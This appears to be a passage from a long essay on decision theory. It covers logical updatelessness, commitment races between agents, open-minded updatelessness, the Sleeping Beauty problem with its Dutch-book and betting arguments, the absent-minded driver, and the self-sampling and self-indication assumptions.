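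### What an agent learns by thinking

Unlike a coin flip, a mathematical fact could not have turned out differently. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even and would have given you $10,000 if it were odd. Before you calculate the digit, you are 50% confident of each, so paying is again worth an expected $4,950. After you find that it is even, the world in which Omega pays you is impossible. Logical updatelessness means setting aside what you learned by reasoning as well as by observation, so you still pay.

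In 2009, Dai gave his program a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplied beliefs about what would follow from each output. He described the handling of logical uncertainty as an open problem.

Two games that cousin_it listed show why an agent might want to set aside its own reasoning. In one, you face Newcomb's problem and have far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons that you will simulate it, learn its prediction and then take both boxes, because by then the contents are fixed. So it leaves the opaque box empty, and you get $1,000. In the other, two players each write down a dollar amount. If the amounts add up to $10 or less, both get what they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. A human playing against a superintelligence can write $9, knowing that the superintelligence will foresee this and settle for $1. In both games the more capable player does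 worse because it responds to whatever it works out.

Nesov thought these games proved little, since the weaker player in them is like a rock that does the same thing regardless of what its opponent is like. Thirteen years later, Dai replied that the weaker player isn't a rock, because it chooses its move by reasoning about how its opponent decides. Dai wrote that logical updatelessness looks like the obvious remedy, but that how to achieve it without creating other problems is still an open question.

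One difficulty is that an agent has to calculate to find the best policy. If it set aside all its mathematics, it could not work out that half of $10,000 is more than half of $100. It has to rely on some results and disregard others, and it needs a reason for choosing which ones.

A commenter under Soto's post would draw the line between computation and observation. His agent acts on everything it works out and sets aside only what it observes. It pays when Omega tosses a real coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. He accepts that it will lose some money this way. Soto replied that many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, deny a sharp line between knowledge from reasoning and knowledge from experience. He was more worried that other agents might not respect the line and would exploit those who did. The commenter saw no fuzziness,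 at least for a program with a defined prior and observation channel. He may be right about programs, but a person who looks up a digit of pi in a book learns by observation something she could have calculated, and it isn't clear which side of the line her knowledge falls on.

### Commitment races

If others adapt to what you are going to do, it can help to settle your policy before you know much about them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

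Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this can happen to any agents that consider only the consequences of their actions. Such agents give in to credible threats, however unfair, and make threats when they expect the victim to give in. Each gains by committing before the others do, although each would choose a wiser commitment if it thought for longer. An agent commits first in the relevant sense if it settles its policy before it finds out, or works out, what another agent has settled, which need not mean earlier by the clock. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent in a race has an incentive to do it early.

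In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet, they end up in an all-out war. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of their maximum, which is $66.67 for Ann and $33.33 for Ben. If Ann has committed herself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, they demand $116.67 between them, and each regards the other as a bully.

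Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents can fail to see this coming, because the pressure to be early pushes them to commit before they are wise enough. He is not certain that the problem is a big one, but he says he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

Yudkowsky, commenting on Soto's post, argues that an updateless agent has no reason to fear learning things, because it can respond to information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees but says the problem remains, because the agent must still decide in advance which of its actions may depend on what it learns. If Ann lets her demand depend on Ben's, she avoids a fight with a stubborn Ben, but she also gives him a reason to be stubborn. Soto knows of no rule that settles this regardless of the agent's priors. Agents with different priors will therefore adopt different policies,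 which may conflict.

Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will help. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human but not a copy of yourself, and he expects bargaining to be more like playing the copy. This is a good reason not to assume that the problem will disappear as agents become more intelligent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because one player of Go has to lose, while both drivers in Chicken want to avoid the crash. Soto allows that skill at cooperating might grow faster than skill at exploiting others, but he sees no argument that it must.

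### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent that commits early may also not have thought of a relevant possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if she keeps going and he swerves, −1 if she swerves for him, and −10 if they crash. She expects him to swerve if he foresees that she will always keep going, so she adopts that policy. Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

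Let p be the prior probability she should have given to the other driver being crazy. Always keeping going is worth −10p, because she crashes only with crazy drivers. Swerving whenever the other driver keeps going is worth −1, since a sane driver will predict it and keep going too. So she should swerve if p is more than 10%. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the newly considered possibility of crazy drivers and sticks to her original plan. An open-minded one asks what her prior should have been if she had thought of crazy drivers, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. If she decides that she should have considered both kinds of driver equally likely, keeping going is worth −5, so she swerves.

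But a sane driver can predict this too, so he keeps going to make Alice think of crazy drivers, and she swerves for him. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy by her revised prior and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer that she follow the best policy, even if she is sometimes exploited. That seems reasonable, since the alternative is to let her early ignorance permanently decide what she does.

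It is less clear how she should revise the prior. One popular rule keeps the odds between the possibilities she already had in mind the same. If she thought rain twice as likely as sunshine and then remembers that it might snow, she should still think rain twice as likely as sunshine. Critics object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Remembering that it might snow could remind her that it is January, and so make sunshine less likely compared with rain.

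Dai has become more doubtful about UDT, and in his 2023 post he was "really not sure" that it was on the right track. He counted at least seven major open problems in decision theory, where there had once been one. They include commitment races and logical updatelessness. Another is that UDT assumes an agent who can read its own code to work out which other agents decide as it does, which humans can't do. He also worried about a lone causal decision theorist in a population of agents who cooperate with their own kind. If nobody can tell who is who, and random pairs play the dilemma with the $1,000,000 payoffs from the last section, she gets $1,001,000 every time, more than anyone else. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of these problems, and he had mostly turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress.

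Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an agent keeps its properties over time and sketch basic results for several versions of UDT. Results like these could show which agents would want to stay as they are, but an agent can want that and still have a bad prior.

### Whether reflection can decide what to set aside

Idealized deliberation is a way of learning. As Hugh's copies work, they prove theorems, think of possibilities he had missed and find holes in his arguments. If Hugh asks them how updateless he should be, they will have learned a good deal by the time they answer. If they recommend that he go back to some earlier prior, they will have picked that prior using their later beliefs, so they seem to be assuming an answer to his question in order to reach one.

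For most questions, this does no harm. Before Hugh asks for 351 × 5019, he wants to act on whatever number comes back, just as the best policy for the urn is to keep count of the balls. An updateless Hugh would use the machine in the same way as an ordinary one, except when someone else's behaviour depends on what Hugh would do with the result, as in Omega's game or a negotiation with a rival who can predict him.

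The coin toss is not a serious problem either. Hugh knows that the coin landed tails, but he can still say exactly what he believed before the toss. He could even put the case to a copy without mentioning how the coin landed. The copy would tell him that paying is the better policy, which he already knew. Hugh wants to know whether he should follow that policy now, and the copy's ignorance doesn't make it better able to answer that.

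Updateless choice gets harder when deliberation changes Hugh's idea of what a reasonable prior is. An open-minded Hugh follows the policy that is best by the prior he now thinks he should have had. If he can say after the toss that he should have been certain of tails, he will never pay Omega, and his theory is just ordinary updating. So he has to separate discoveries about what happened from discoveries about what it was reasonable to believe. This is easy for a coin. For a digit of pi, he can argue that a reasonable prior assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, but also that no one could be expected to know the trillionth digit without calculating it. In a comment on Demski's post, a contributor to the original proposal counted "philosophy", meaning reflection on the principles for setting priors, as a legitimate reason to revise one's prior. But Macé and colleagues leave open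 how an agent should handle such reflection, and a long deliberation about decision theory would include a great deal of it.

Whether the circle is vicious depends on whether Hugh can still correct a bad start. People always use their current standards of evidence to revise those standards, and this often works. An overconfident forecaster can look through her old forecasts, see how many were wrong and become more cautious. If she were fully updateless, she would notice the same errors, but she would become more cautious only if her original prior favoured doing so. Her policy would already be the best one available by that prior, so further reflection would never give her a reason to abandon it, and the circle would be vicious.

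For someone who updates in the ordinary way, it is only awkward. As Dai noted, she would make herself someone who pays if she heard of Omega's game before the toss, so reflection can lead her towards being updateless. A fully updateless agent can't return to ordinary updating as easily. This is a good reason for Hugh to begin without firm commitments and adopt them one at a time, in cases he understands well, such as the hitchhiker's. But he may then lose a commitment race to someone who thought less and committed earlier. How much that should worry him depends on how common such races are, which he has to estimate with whatever beliefs he has by then.

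## Whether the Sleeping Beauty problem has an answer to find

Hugh has to know when he has learned something before he can decide how much of it to set aside. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, careful people disagree about whether Beauty learns anything relevant when she wakes.

On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty their plan. They will wake her on Monday, then toss a fair coin, and wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. A drug will make her forget each waking, and nothing in the room will show what day it is. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

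The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a version of the problem in 1997, gave reasons for two answers and chose neither. Philosophers took it up after Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) argued for 1/3. Most positions published since then are thirder ones, according to Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026), but halfers are still producing new defences.

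### Where Elga and Lewis put the one half

When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Elga argues that they are equally likely:

1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. The two wakings feel the same, and the same facts about the world hold on both days. So tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday get equal credence.
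2. It makes no difference whether the researchers toss the coin before or after Monday's waking, since they need the result only on Monday night. So we can suppose that they toss it afterwards.
3. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would be thinking about a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet. Her credence in heads should then be 1/2, so heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday also get equal credence.
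4. The three credences are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 with an argument for 1/2:

1. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2.
2. Only new, relevant evidence should change a credence.
3. Waking gives her no new evidence about the coin. She knew all along that she would wake at least once and that it would feel like this.
4. So her credence in heads is still 1/2, and the two tails situations share the rest, with 1/4 each.

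Lewis agrees with Elga that the two tails situations are equally likely. He also agrees that if the researchers tell Beauty it is Monday, she should rule out tails-and-Tuesday and keep the odds between the other two situations as they were. Lewis gives heads a credence of 1/2 and tails-and-Monday 1/4, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Most people find this hard to believe, but Lewis accepted it.

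Both philosophers therefore think that learning that it is Monday should make Beauty more confident of heads. Elga starts with a credence of 1/2 after she learns this and infers 1/3 before it, while Lewis starts with 1/2 before she learns it and infers 2/3 after. They disagree because Lewis thinks that waking gives Beauty no new evidence about the coin. Elga accepts that waking does not rule out any way the world might be, but he thinks that her credence should change anyway because, once she wakes, the day is relevant to the coin. If it is Tuesday, the coin landed tails.

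Elga admits that this is strange. On Sunday, Beauty knows that she will wake with a credence of 1/3, without learning any new facts about the world or suffering any lapse in her thinking. Yet she should not adopt that credence on Sunday. Her case is therefore a counterexample to a principle defended by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which implies that you should already hold any opinion you know you will reach in this way.

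### The double halfer

Some halfers, called double halfers, avoid Lewis's 2/3 by holding that Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. On their view, Beauty should first update her beliefs about what the world is like, then divide each possible world's credence among the moments in it that might be now. Ackermans counts Bostrom among the double halfers for his paper *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007).

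The main drawback is that double halfers have to give up the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. Before Beauty learns that it is Monday, they consider heads-and-Monday twice as likely as tails-and-Monday. The news rules out only tails-and-Tuesday, yet they then consider the two remaining situations equally likely. If you learned that one of three suspects had an alibi, you would not usually change your mind about which of the other two was more likely to be guilty, unless the alibi was also evidence about them.

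In the dissertation *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), whose chapter on Beauty became an article in 2010, Briggs raises a related problem using a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum. A friend shows Beauty a red piece of paper on one day and a blue one on the other, with the order decided by a separate coin toss. If she sees red, the usual halfer rule has her keep every world in which she sees red at some waking: heads with red on Monday, tails with red on Monday, and tails with red on Tuesday. These worlds are equally likely, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Blue paper has the same effect, so Beauty knows that looking at the paper will make her a thirder whatever its colour, even though the colour has nothing to do with the coin. Briggs counts this instability in favour of thirding.

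Ackermans has a new argument against Lewis's position. Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, before the researchers decide whether to wake her. She has the dream however the coin lands, so by Lewis's principle her credence in heads during the dream is still 1/2. But she doesn't know which day it is, so part of that 1/2 is her credence that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out only that possibility, so her credence in heads drops below 1/2. If she began with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations of coin and day, it drops to 1/3.

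A follower of Lewis could reply that the original Beauty does not dream. But she can still work out what she would have believed if she had, and Ackermans asks why she should not adopt that belief, since the dream is no evidence about the coin. This is a strong argument against Lewis because it uses only rules that he accepted. It doesn't work against double halfers, who already refuse to update this way on news about what day it is.

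### What a ticket is worth

Bets seem to offer a way to settle the question, since a wrong credence ought to cost money. Suppose someone offers Beauty a ticket at every waking that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. In two typical experiments, one with heads and one with tails, she buys three tickets and one pays, so the fair price is 33 cents. If the researchers cancel any ticket bought on Tuesday, only two tickets count and one pays, so the fair price is 50 cents.

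Each side can explain both prices. When every ticket counts, a halfer reasons that Beauty buys two losing tickets on tails. At a price of x, she has a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 − x and a 1/2 chance of losing 2x, which balance when x is 1/3. When Tuesday's ticket is void, a thirder assigns probability 1/3 to today's ticket being void. That leaves equal chances of gaining 1 − x and losing x, which balance when x is 1/2. Since the two sides agree on these prices, they disagree only about where the extra weight on tails comes from.

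A more demanding test is whether someone is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a $15 ticket that pays $30 on tails. At each waking, he sells her a $10 ticket that pays $20 on heads. A halfer would consider every ticket fairly priced, and would be glad to buy if each payout were a few cents higher. If the coin lands heads, she spends $25 and gets back $20. If it lands tails, she spends $35 and gets back $30. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't, since he could go to sleep when she does, take the same drug and sell her a ticket whenever they wake up together.

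### One credence for each theory of choice

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius anticipated this kind of bet and saw that only some halfers would accept it. Both wakings feel the same to Beauty, so if she buys a ticket now, she can be practically sure that she buys one at any other waking too. An evidential decision theorist takes this into account and expects to gain $10 on heads and lose $20 on tails. Even with a credence of 1/2, she values buying at −$5 and refuses. A causal decision theorist ignores the other waking, because her choice now has no effect on it, and buys.

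Briggs found that thirders who follow EDT can also be led into a sure loss. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she can accept another that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She gives tails a credence of 2/3 and expects to win the $5 twice if the coin lands tails, so the waking bet comes out even (2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = 0), and she would accept it for a few extra cents. She then loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

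| | Credence in heads 1/3 | Credence in heads 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal decision theory** | Safe | Loses $5 to Hitchcock's bets |
| **Evidential decision theory** | Loses $5 to Briggs's bets | Safe |

Briggs also proved that the two safe combinations are immune to every Dutch book of this kind, assuming, among other things, that Beauty bets the same way whenever she can't tell two wakings apart. To avoid a sure loss, she has to give tails double weight exactly once. A thirder who follows CDT does so in her credence, and a halfer who follows EDT does so when she adds up the payoffs. A halfer who follows CDT never does it, and a thirder who follows EDT does it twice.

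This makes the answer depend on how one responds to Newcomb's problem. Someone who takes one box on evidential grounds has a reason to be a halfer, and someone who takes two boxes has a reason to be a thirder. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position along these lines, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that EDT does not always protect Beauty from a Dutch book. In his variant, Beauty wakes on both days, and one coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Suppose she wakes in a white room. Either it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room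 was black. Conitzer expects both halfers and thirders to give each possibility 1/3, since each world still possible has exactly two wakings and one white room. Beauty is therefore 2/3 confident that the second coin landed "opposite".

On Sunday, she can buy a $20 ticket that pays $42 if the second coin lands grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy a $24 ticket that pays $33 if it lands "opposite". A causal decision theorist buys the Sunday ticket but turns down the other, because its expected payout is 2/3 × $33 = $22, less than its price. An evidential decision theorist in a white room is sure that if she buys, she would buy in a black room too. She therefore expects to gain $18 on two tickets if the coin landed "opposite" and to lose $24 on one if it landed grey. Her expected gain is 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4, so she buys. Since she also bought the Sunday ticket,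 she loses $2 either way. She spends $44 and gets back $42 if the coin landed grey, and spends $68 and gets back $66 if it landed "opposite".

Beauty goes wrong because being in a white room rules out the one world in which buying in a black room would lose her money, so she counts only the black rooms where buying makes money. She could avoid this mistake by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, but this is implausible. As Conitzer points out, if we see someone being kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right.

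Memory loss is not essential either. Conitzer assigns the white and black rooms to two women who reason alike and share a bank account, and they lose money in the same way. He thinks, though, that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality when it falls on two people.

He argues against EDT and does not claim to have refuted halfers. But if his argument works, halfers lose their protection against Hitchcock's bets, and CDT with 1/3 is the only combination in the table that survives everything. Someone who rejects CDT because of the dilemma against a copy may still not accept this result. She could also conclude that choosing bet by bet is a mistake, since anyone who compared whole plans on Sunday would have seen the loss coming.

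### The driver who cannot tell the exits apart

Piccione and Rubinstein used another example to show how a plan can conflict with a choice made in the moment. A driver has to take the second exit on a motorway to get home. Getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look identical, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

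If the driver plans to exit whenever he can, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he plans never to exit, he gets 1, so that is the better plan. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth 2 on average (half of 0 plus half of 4), while driving on is worth 1. If he acts on this, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

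He can do better by leaving it partly to chance. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit. He gets home if he passes the first and takes the second, and he reaches the motel if he passes both:

expected value = 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. So before he sets out, his best plan is to drive on two times in three.

Suppose he is following this plan when an exit appears. In three typical trips, he reaches the first exit three times and the second exit twice. If he counts every arrival, as a thirder counts every waking, his credence that this is the first exit is 3/5. If he is at the first exit, driving on is worth 2, because at the next exit he has a 1/3 chance of getting 4 and a 2/3 chance of getting 1. If he is at the second, driving on is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. Overall, driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6,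 and exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Since neither is better, he has no reason to abandon his plan.

If he reasons like a halfer, he assigns 1/3 to the trips that end at the first exit and divides the other 2/3 equally between the two exits, so his credence that this is the first exit is 2/3. On causal grounds, driving on is then worth about 1.67 and exiting about 1.33, so he always drives on and gets 1 instead of an average of 4/3. A halfer who follows EDT avoids this loss because she treats her choice as evidence of what she does at both exits, and so arrives at the planner's formula. Conitzer credits Schwarz with this result and notes that the driver's case supports the same pairing of theories and credences as Beauty's bets do.

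### Acting without a credence

The planner at the start of the journey needed only his payoffs, the formula and the fact that he would behave the same way at both exits. He never had to ask how likely it was that he was at the first exit. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory applies this approach to Beauty. She keeps the ordinary probability of 1/2 for the coin, treats her choice at one waking as her choice at all indistinguishable wakings, and picks whatever is best by her own values. If she buys the $1 ticket at price x, she gains 1 − x on heads and loses 2x on tails, so she will pay up to 33 cents without having to decide what her credence in heads is when she wakes.

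Updateless decision theory gets the same results. A planner who compared policies on Sunday would turn down the waking ticket in Conitzer's game, because always buying it gains $18 half the time and loses $24 the other half. In cousin_it's explanation of the theory, Beauty can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Until she finds out, she thinks of herself as being at both wakings.

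Resolving the problem would mean finding the right credence. Armstrong instead tries to dissolve it by showing that nothing is left to find out once Beauty knows what to do. This is convincing for bets whose winnings are pooled across her awakenings, because the facts and her values determine a price that nobody disputes.

One objection is that Beauty may want to know what to believe even when she has nothing to decide. Suppose that if the coin landed tails, the researchers also sold her house. She can't prevent the sale, but she can wonder how worried to be, and knowing what a ticket is worth won't help her. Someone who thinks the problem has no answer could reply that she already knows everything relevant, because the house is gone in half of all experiments and in two-thirds of all wakings. But Beauty wants to know about the waking she is in now, and it isn't obvious that she is confused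 to want this.

Another difficulty is that people's values can make them act as if they held either of the two disputed credences. Suppose the coin decides whether researchers create one person or two, in identical rooms, and each person can buy the ticket that pays $1 on heads. If they care about everyone's total winnings, Armstrong's method has them pay up to 33 cents, as if their credence in heads were one third. If they care about the average per person, a loss on tails counts only once, and they pay up to 50 cents, as if their credence were one half.

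The right values are sometimes obvious, but they are less so when each person cares only about her own money. She then has to decide how much weight to give a world that contains two people, either of whom might be her. Her answer is 33 cents if she counts both and 50 cents if she counts one. This choice is hard to distinguish from the original dispute about whether extra wakings should make tails more likely.

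Even when Beauty cares only about the truth, her best credence depends on how she counts her wakings. Briggs measures the inaccuracy of a credence by its squared distance from the truth, so a credence of c in heads has an inaccuracy of (1 − c)² if the coin lands heads and c² if it lands tails. If Beauty wants to minimize her expected total inaccuracy over all wakings, tails counts twice and her best credence is 1/3, but it is 1/2 if she wants to minimize the expected average per waking within each experiment. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should care about the total and evidential decision theorists about the average.

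Schwarz defended Lewis's halfer position in 2025 by arguing for an averaging rule. Ackermans shows that the rule is sensitive to details that should not matter. If the drug erases the memory of Monday's waking only when the coin lands tails, as in Schwarz's version, the rule gives 1/2. In Lewis's version, the drug erases that memory however the coin lands, and the rule gives 1/3, because if the coin lands heads, the average also includes a later moment when Beauty has forgotten everything. Elga's version adds a second dose on Tuesday, and the rule gives 3/7.

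In a more extreme case, tails leads to a million wakings, and the researchers tell Beauty the date on every day except Monday and Tuesday. When she wakes without knowing the date, the rule makes her 99.9998% sure of heads. Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. The repaired rule gives 1/2 in all of these cases, but the answer changes if she has dreams. So far, attempts to derive the credence from accuracy have depended on a choice between totals and averages, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which to use.

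### What Hugh's copies might report

If Hugh gives the problem to HCH, the tree might find that 1/3 is simply correct. The root would report that the dream argument refutes Lewis's version of the 1/2 answer, that the double halfer's credence changes when she looks at a piece of paper, and that EDT can't protect halfers from a sure loss. It could also explain that 1/2 is tempting because it correctly answers a question about experiments rather than wakings. The root would still have to check where counting wakings leads in other cases, because the general principle behind it, the self-indication assumption, has consequences that many people find hard to accept.

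The copies might instead conclude that "how likely is heads?" conflates two questions. Peter J. Lewis argues for something like this in *Credence and self-location* (2010). He thinks that Beauty's credence that the coin landed heads should be 1/2, and that her credence that it landed heads and today is Monday should be 1/3. This is hard to accept because Beauty knows, whenever she is awake, that the two claims are either both true or both false. Lewis thinks the mistake is to treat a claim about the world as a special kind of claim about one's place in it. If he is right, a good tree would stop looking for a single number and tell Hugh which of the two credences he needs for a given purpose.

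The copies might all agree that Beauty's credence should be 1/3 if she follows CDT and 1/2 if she follows EDT, yet never agree on which theory she should follow. The root could then only pass the disagreement on to whichever copies in the tree are working on Newcomb's problem. Hugh would have reduced two hard questions to one, but if the copies could not settle Newcomb's problem, he would still not know what Beauty should believe.

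It would be harder to notice that the tree had only returned Hugh's first hunch. If he pictures the experiment running a thousand times, he will ask his copies what fraction of the wakings follow heads, and they will correctly say a third. If he pictures Beauty on Sunday night, he will ask what she has learned by Monday morning, and they may say she has learned nothing about the coin. Hugh could reach either answer without making an error, because the answer depends on how he divides up the question. He could check for this by having some copies start from the other picture, then seeing whether he still trusts his first answer at the root after reading theirs.

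## Self-sampling, self-indication and what an AI would believe

A copy of Hugh who says Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/3, because tails leads to more wakings, has accepted a way of counting that applies well beyond the Sleeping Beauty problem, and so has a copy who says 1/2. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) links the halfer's answer to the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the thirder's to the self-indication assumption (SIA), two principles Bostrom discussed for reasoning about one's own existence. People have used them to draw conclusions about how long humanity will last and how big the universe is. An AI could use them to estimate the probability that it is in a simulation.

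### One example under both principles

You start with some credence in each possible world W, based on ordinary evidence such as a coin's fairness or the results of astronomy. Call this prior(W). Let n(W) be the number of observers in W whose evidence is the same as yours. Let r(W) be the number in your reference class, which is the set of observers among whom you count yourself as a random member. The principles then differ by one division:

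SIA: credence in W is proportional to prior(W) × n(W)

SSA: credence in W is proportional to prior(W) × n(W) ÷ r(W)

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world contains 10 people or 1,000. Each person wakes alone in a room, and the rooms are numbered from 1 on the outside of their doors. Everyone knows the setup.

Before you see your number, you could be anyone, so n is 10 in the small world and 1,000 in the large one. Under SIA, your existence alone therefore favours the large world by 100 to 1. When you step outside and find that you are number 7, n becomes 1 in both worlds, because each has exactly one number 7, and the odds are even again.

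Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, n ÷ r is 1 in both worlds before you look, so the odds are even. Once you see the 7, n ÷ r is 1/10 in the small world and 1/1,000 in the large one, so you should favour the small world by 100 to 1.

Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) supports this second step by comparing you to a ball drawn from an urn. If the urn holds either one ball or a hundred, numbered from 1, and you draw number 1, you should become confident that it held only one. Defenders of SIA object that someone draws a ball however many the urn holds, whereas you might never have existed. Carlsmith pictures God pulling souls out of a hat of possible people, so that you are more likely to be picked if he pulls out more. Carlsmith admits that this picture relies on suspicious metaphysics.

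Carlsmith gives a case against rejecting both principles and simply keeping the coin's original odds. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, and on tails all ten get red ones. You see that yours is red. Under either principle, your credence in heads should fall to 1/11. Someone who stayed at 1/2 would be ignoring an observation that was ten times as likely on tails.

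### From room numbers to human history

Your birth rank, meaning your place in the sequence of all humans who will ever have lived, is roughly 60 billionth. To present the Doomsday argument, Bostrom compares two hypotheses, on which there will have been 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total. Suppose that after considering asteroids, nuclear war and other risks, you give the smaller total a credence of only 5%. Under SSA, your birth rank is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so your credence in that total should rise to 98%, even though nothing about asteroids or war has changed.

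Under SIA, the argument fails. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people you might have been, so your existence favours it by a factor of 1,000. Your birth rank then counts against it by the same factor, so your credence returns to 5%.

But SIA also supports a gloomy conclusion. We see no sign of other civilizations, so something must stop nearly all of them from spreading visibly through space. Either few planets produce a civilization like ours, or most civilizations fail after reaching our stage. SIA favours the second possibility because it means more observers in our position. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) argues similarly that under SIA we should expect a crowded universe, which seems to conflict with the silence we observe, so something may be suppressing observers. The paper counts this as tacit support for its own model, in which a destructive "infection"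 suppresses them.

### The philosopher who doesn't need the experiment

The most famous objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion. They are about to run a cheap experiment to find out which is true. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. They run it anyway, and the result favours the smaller universe by a thousand to one. She still considers the larger universe a billion times more likely.

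Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, agrees that this is a very bad result, but he points out that the Sleeping Beauty problem leads to the same kind of result when the numbers are bigger. If tails led to a million wakings instead of two, a thirder's credence in heads would be about one in a million. Anyone who answers 1/3 but rejects the philosopher's confidence has to explain why the same reasoning fails with larger numbers.

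Carlsmith also argues that SSA makes people just as presumptuous. Suppose that on both theories we know we are at the centre of a sphere full of observers, and everyone else knows that they are not. Each universe then has one position like ours, so a follower of SIA waits for the experiment. A follower of SSA reasons that we would be a far smaller fraction of the observers in the larger universe, so she bets her house on the smaller one. He adds that nobody should be certain of either principle. In the original case, someone 90% confident in SIA and 10% in SSA might end up only about 90% sure of the larger universe, which is much less extreme, though she would still be betting against the physicists.

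Infinity is a harder problem for SIA. If you give any credence to a universe with infinitely many people in your situation, it will outweigh every finite alternative. You then become certain that the universe is infinite, but you can't compare two infinite universes by counting the people in your situation, because both counts are infinite. Carlsmith considers this the main implication of accepting SIA, and it makes him cautious about applying the principle to the real world.

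*Against Self-Location* (2024) rejects the philosopher's conclusion whichever principle she used. It argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign credences about who or where one is, so such credences should not settle questions in physics. The paper leaves open whether some of this reasoning could be justified in another form. Its argument would be welcome if it worked, but anyone who accepts it still has to say what she should infer about the coin from her red jacket.

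### Whom to count

SSA depends on the reference class, and there is no agreed account of who belongs in it. In another of Carlsmith's coin tosses, if the coin lands heads, God creates one human in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle. If it lands tails, God creates ten humans in white rooms. You find that you are a human in a white room. Under SIA, your credence in heads should be 1/11. Under SSA, it should be 1/11 if chimpanzees are in your reference class and 1/2 if they are not.

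The obvious solution, counting only observers whose evidence is exactly the same as yours, makes n and r equal in every world that contains anyone like you, so you would learn nothing from a red jacket.

The choice of reference class matters just as much in the numbered rooms. Suppose we add a million onlookers to both worlds, who know that they have no number. If they are in your reference class, you are one of 1,000,010 observers in the small world and one of 1,001,000 in the large one. Finding that you are number 7 then leaves the odds almost even, whereas without the onlookers they were 100 to 1 in favor of the small world. So whether the Doomsday argument works can depend on whether we share a reference class with chimpanzees, aliens, or the digital minds that might make up most of a long future. Carlsmith objects to choosing the class in order to escape the argument, because that gives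 no independent reason to believe the result.

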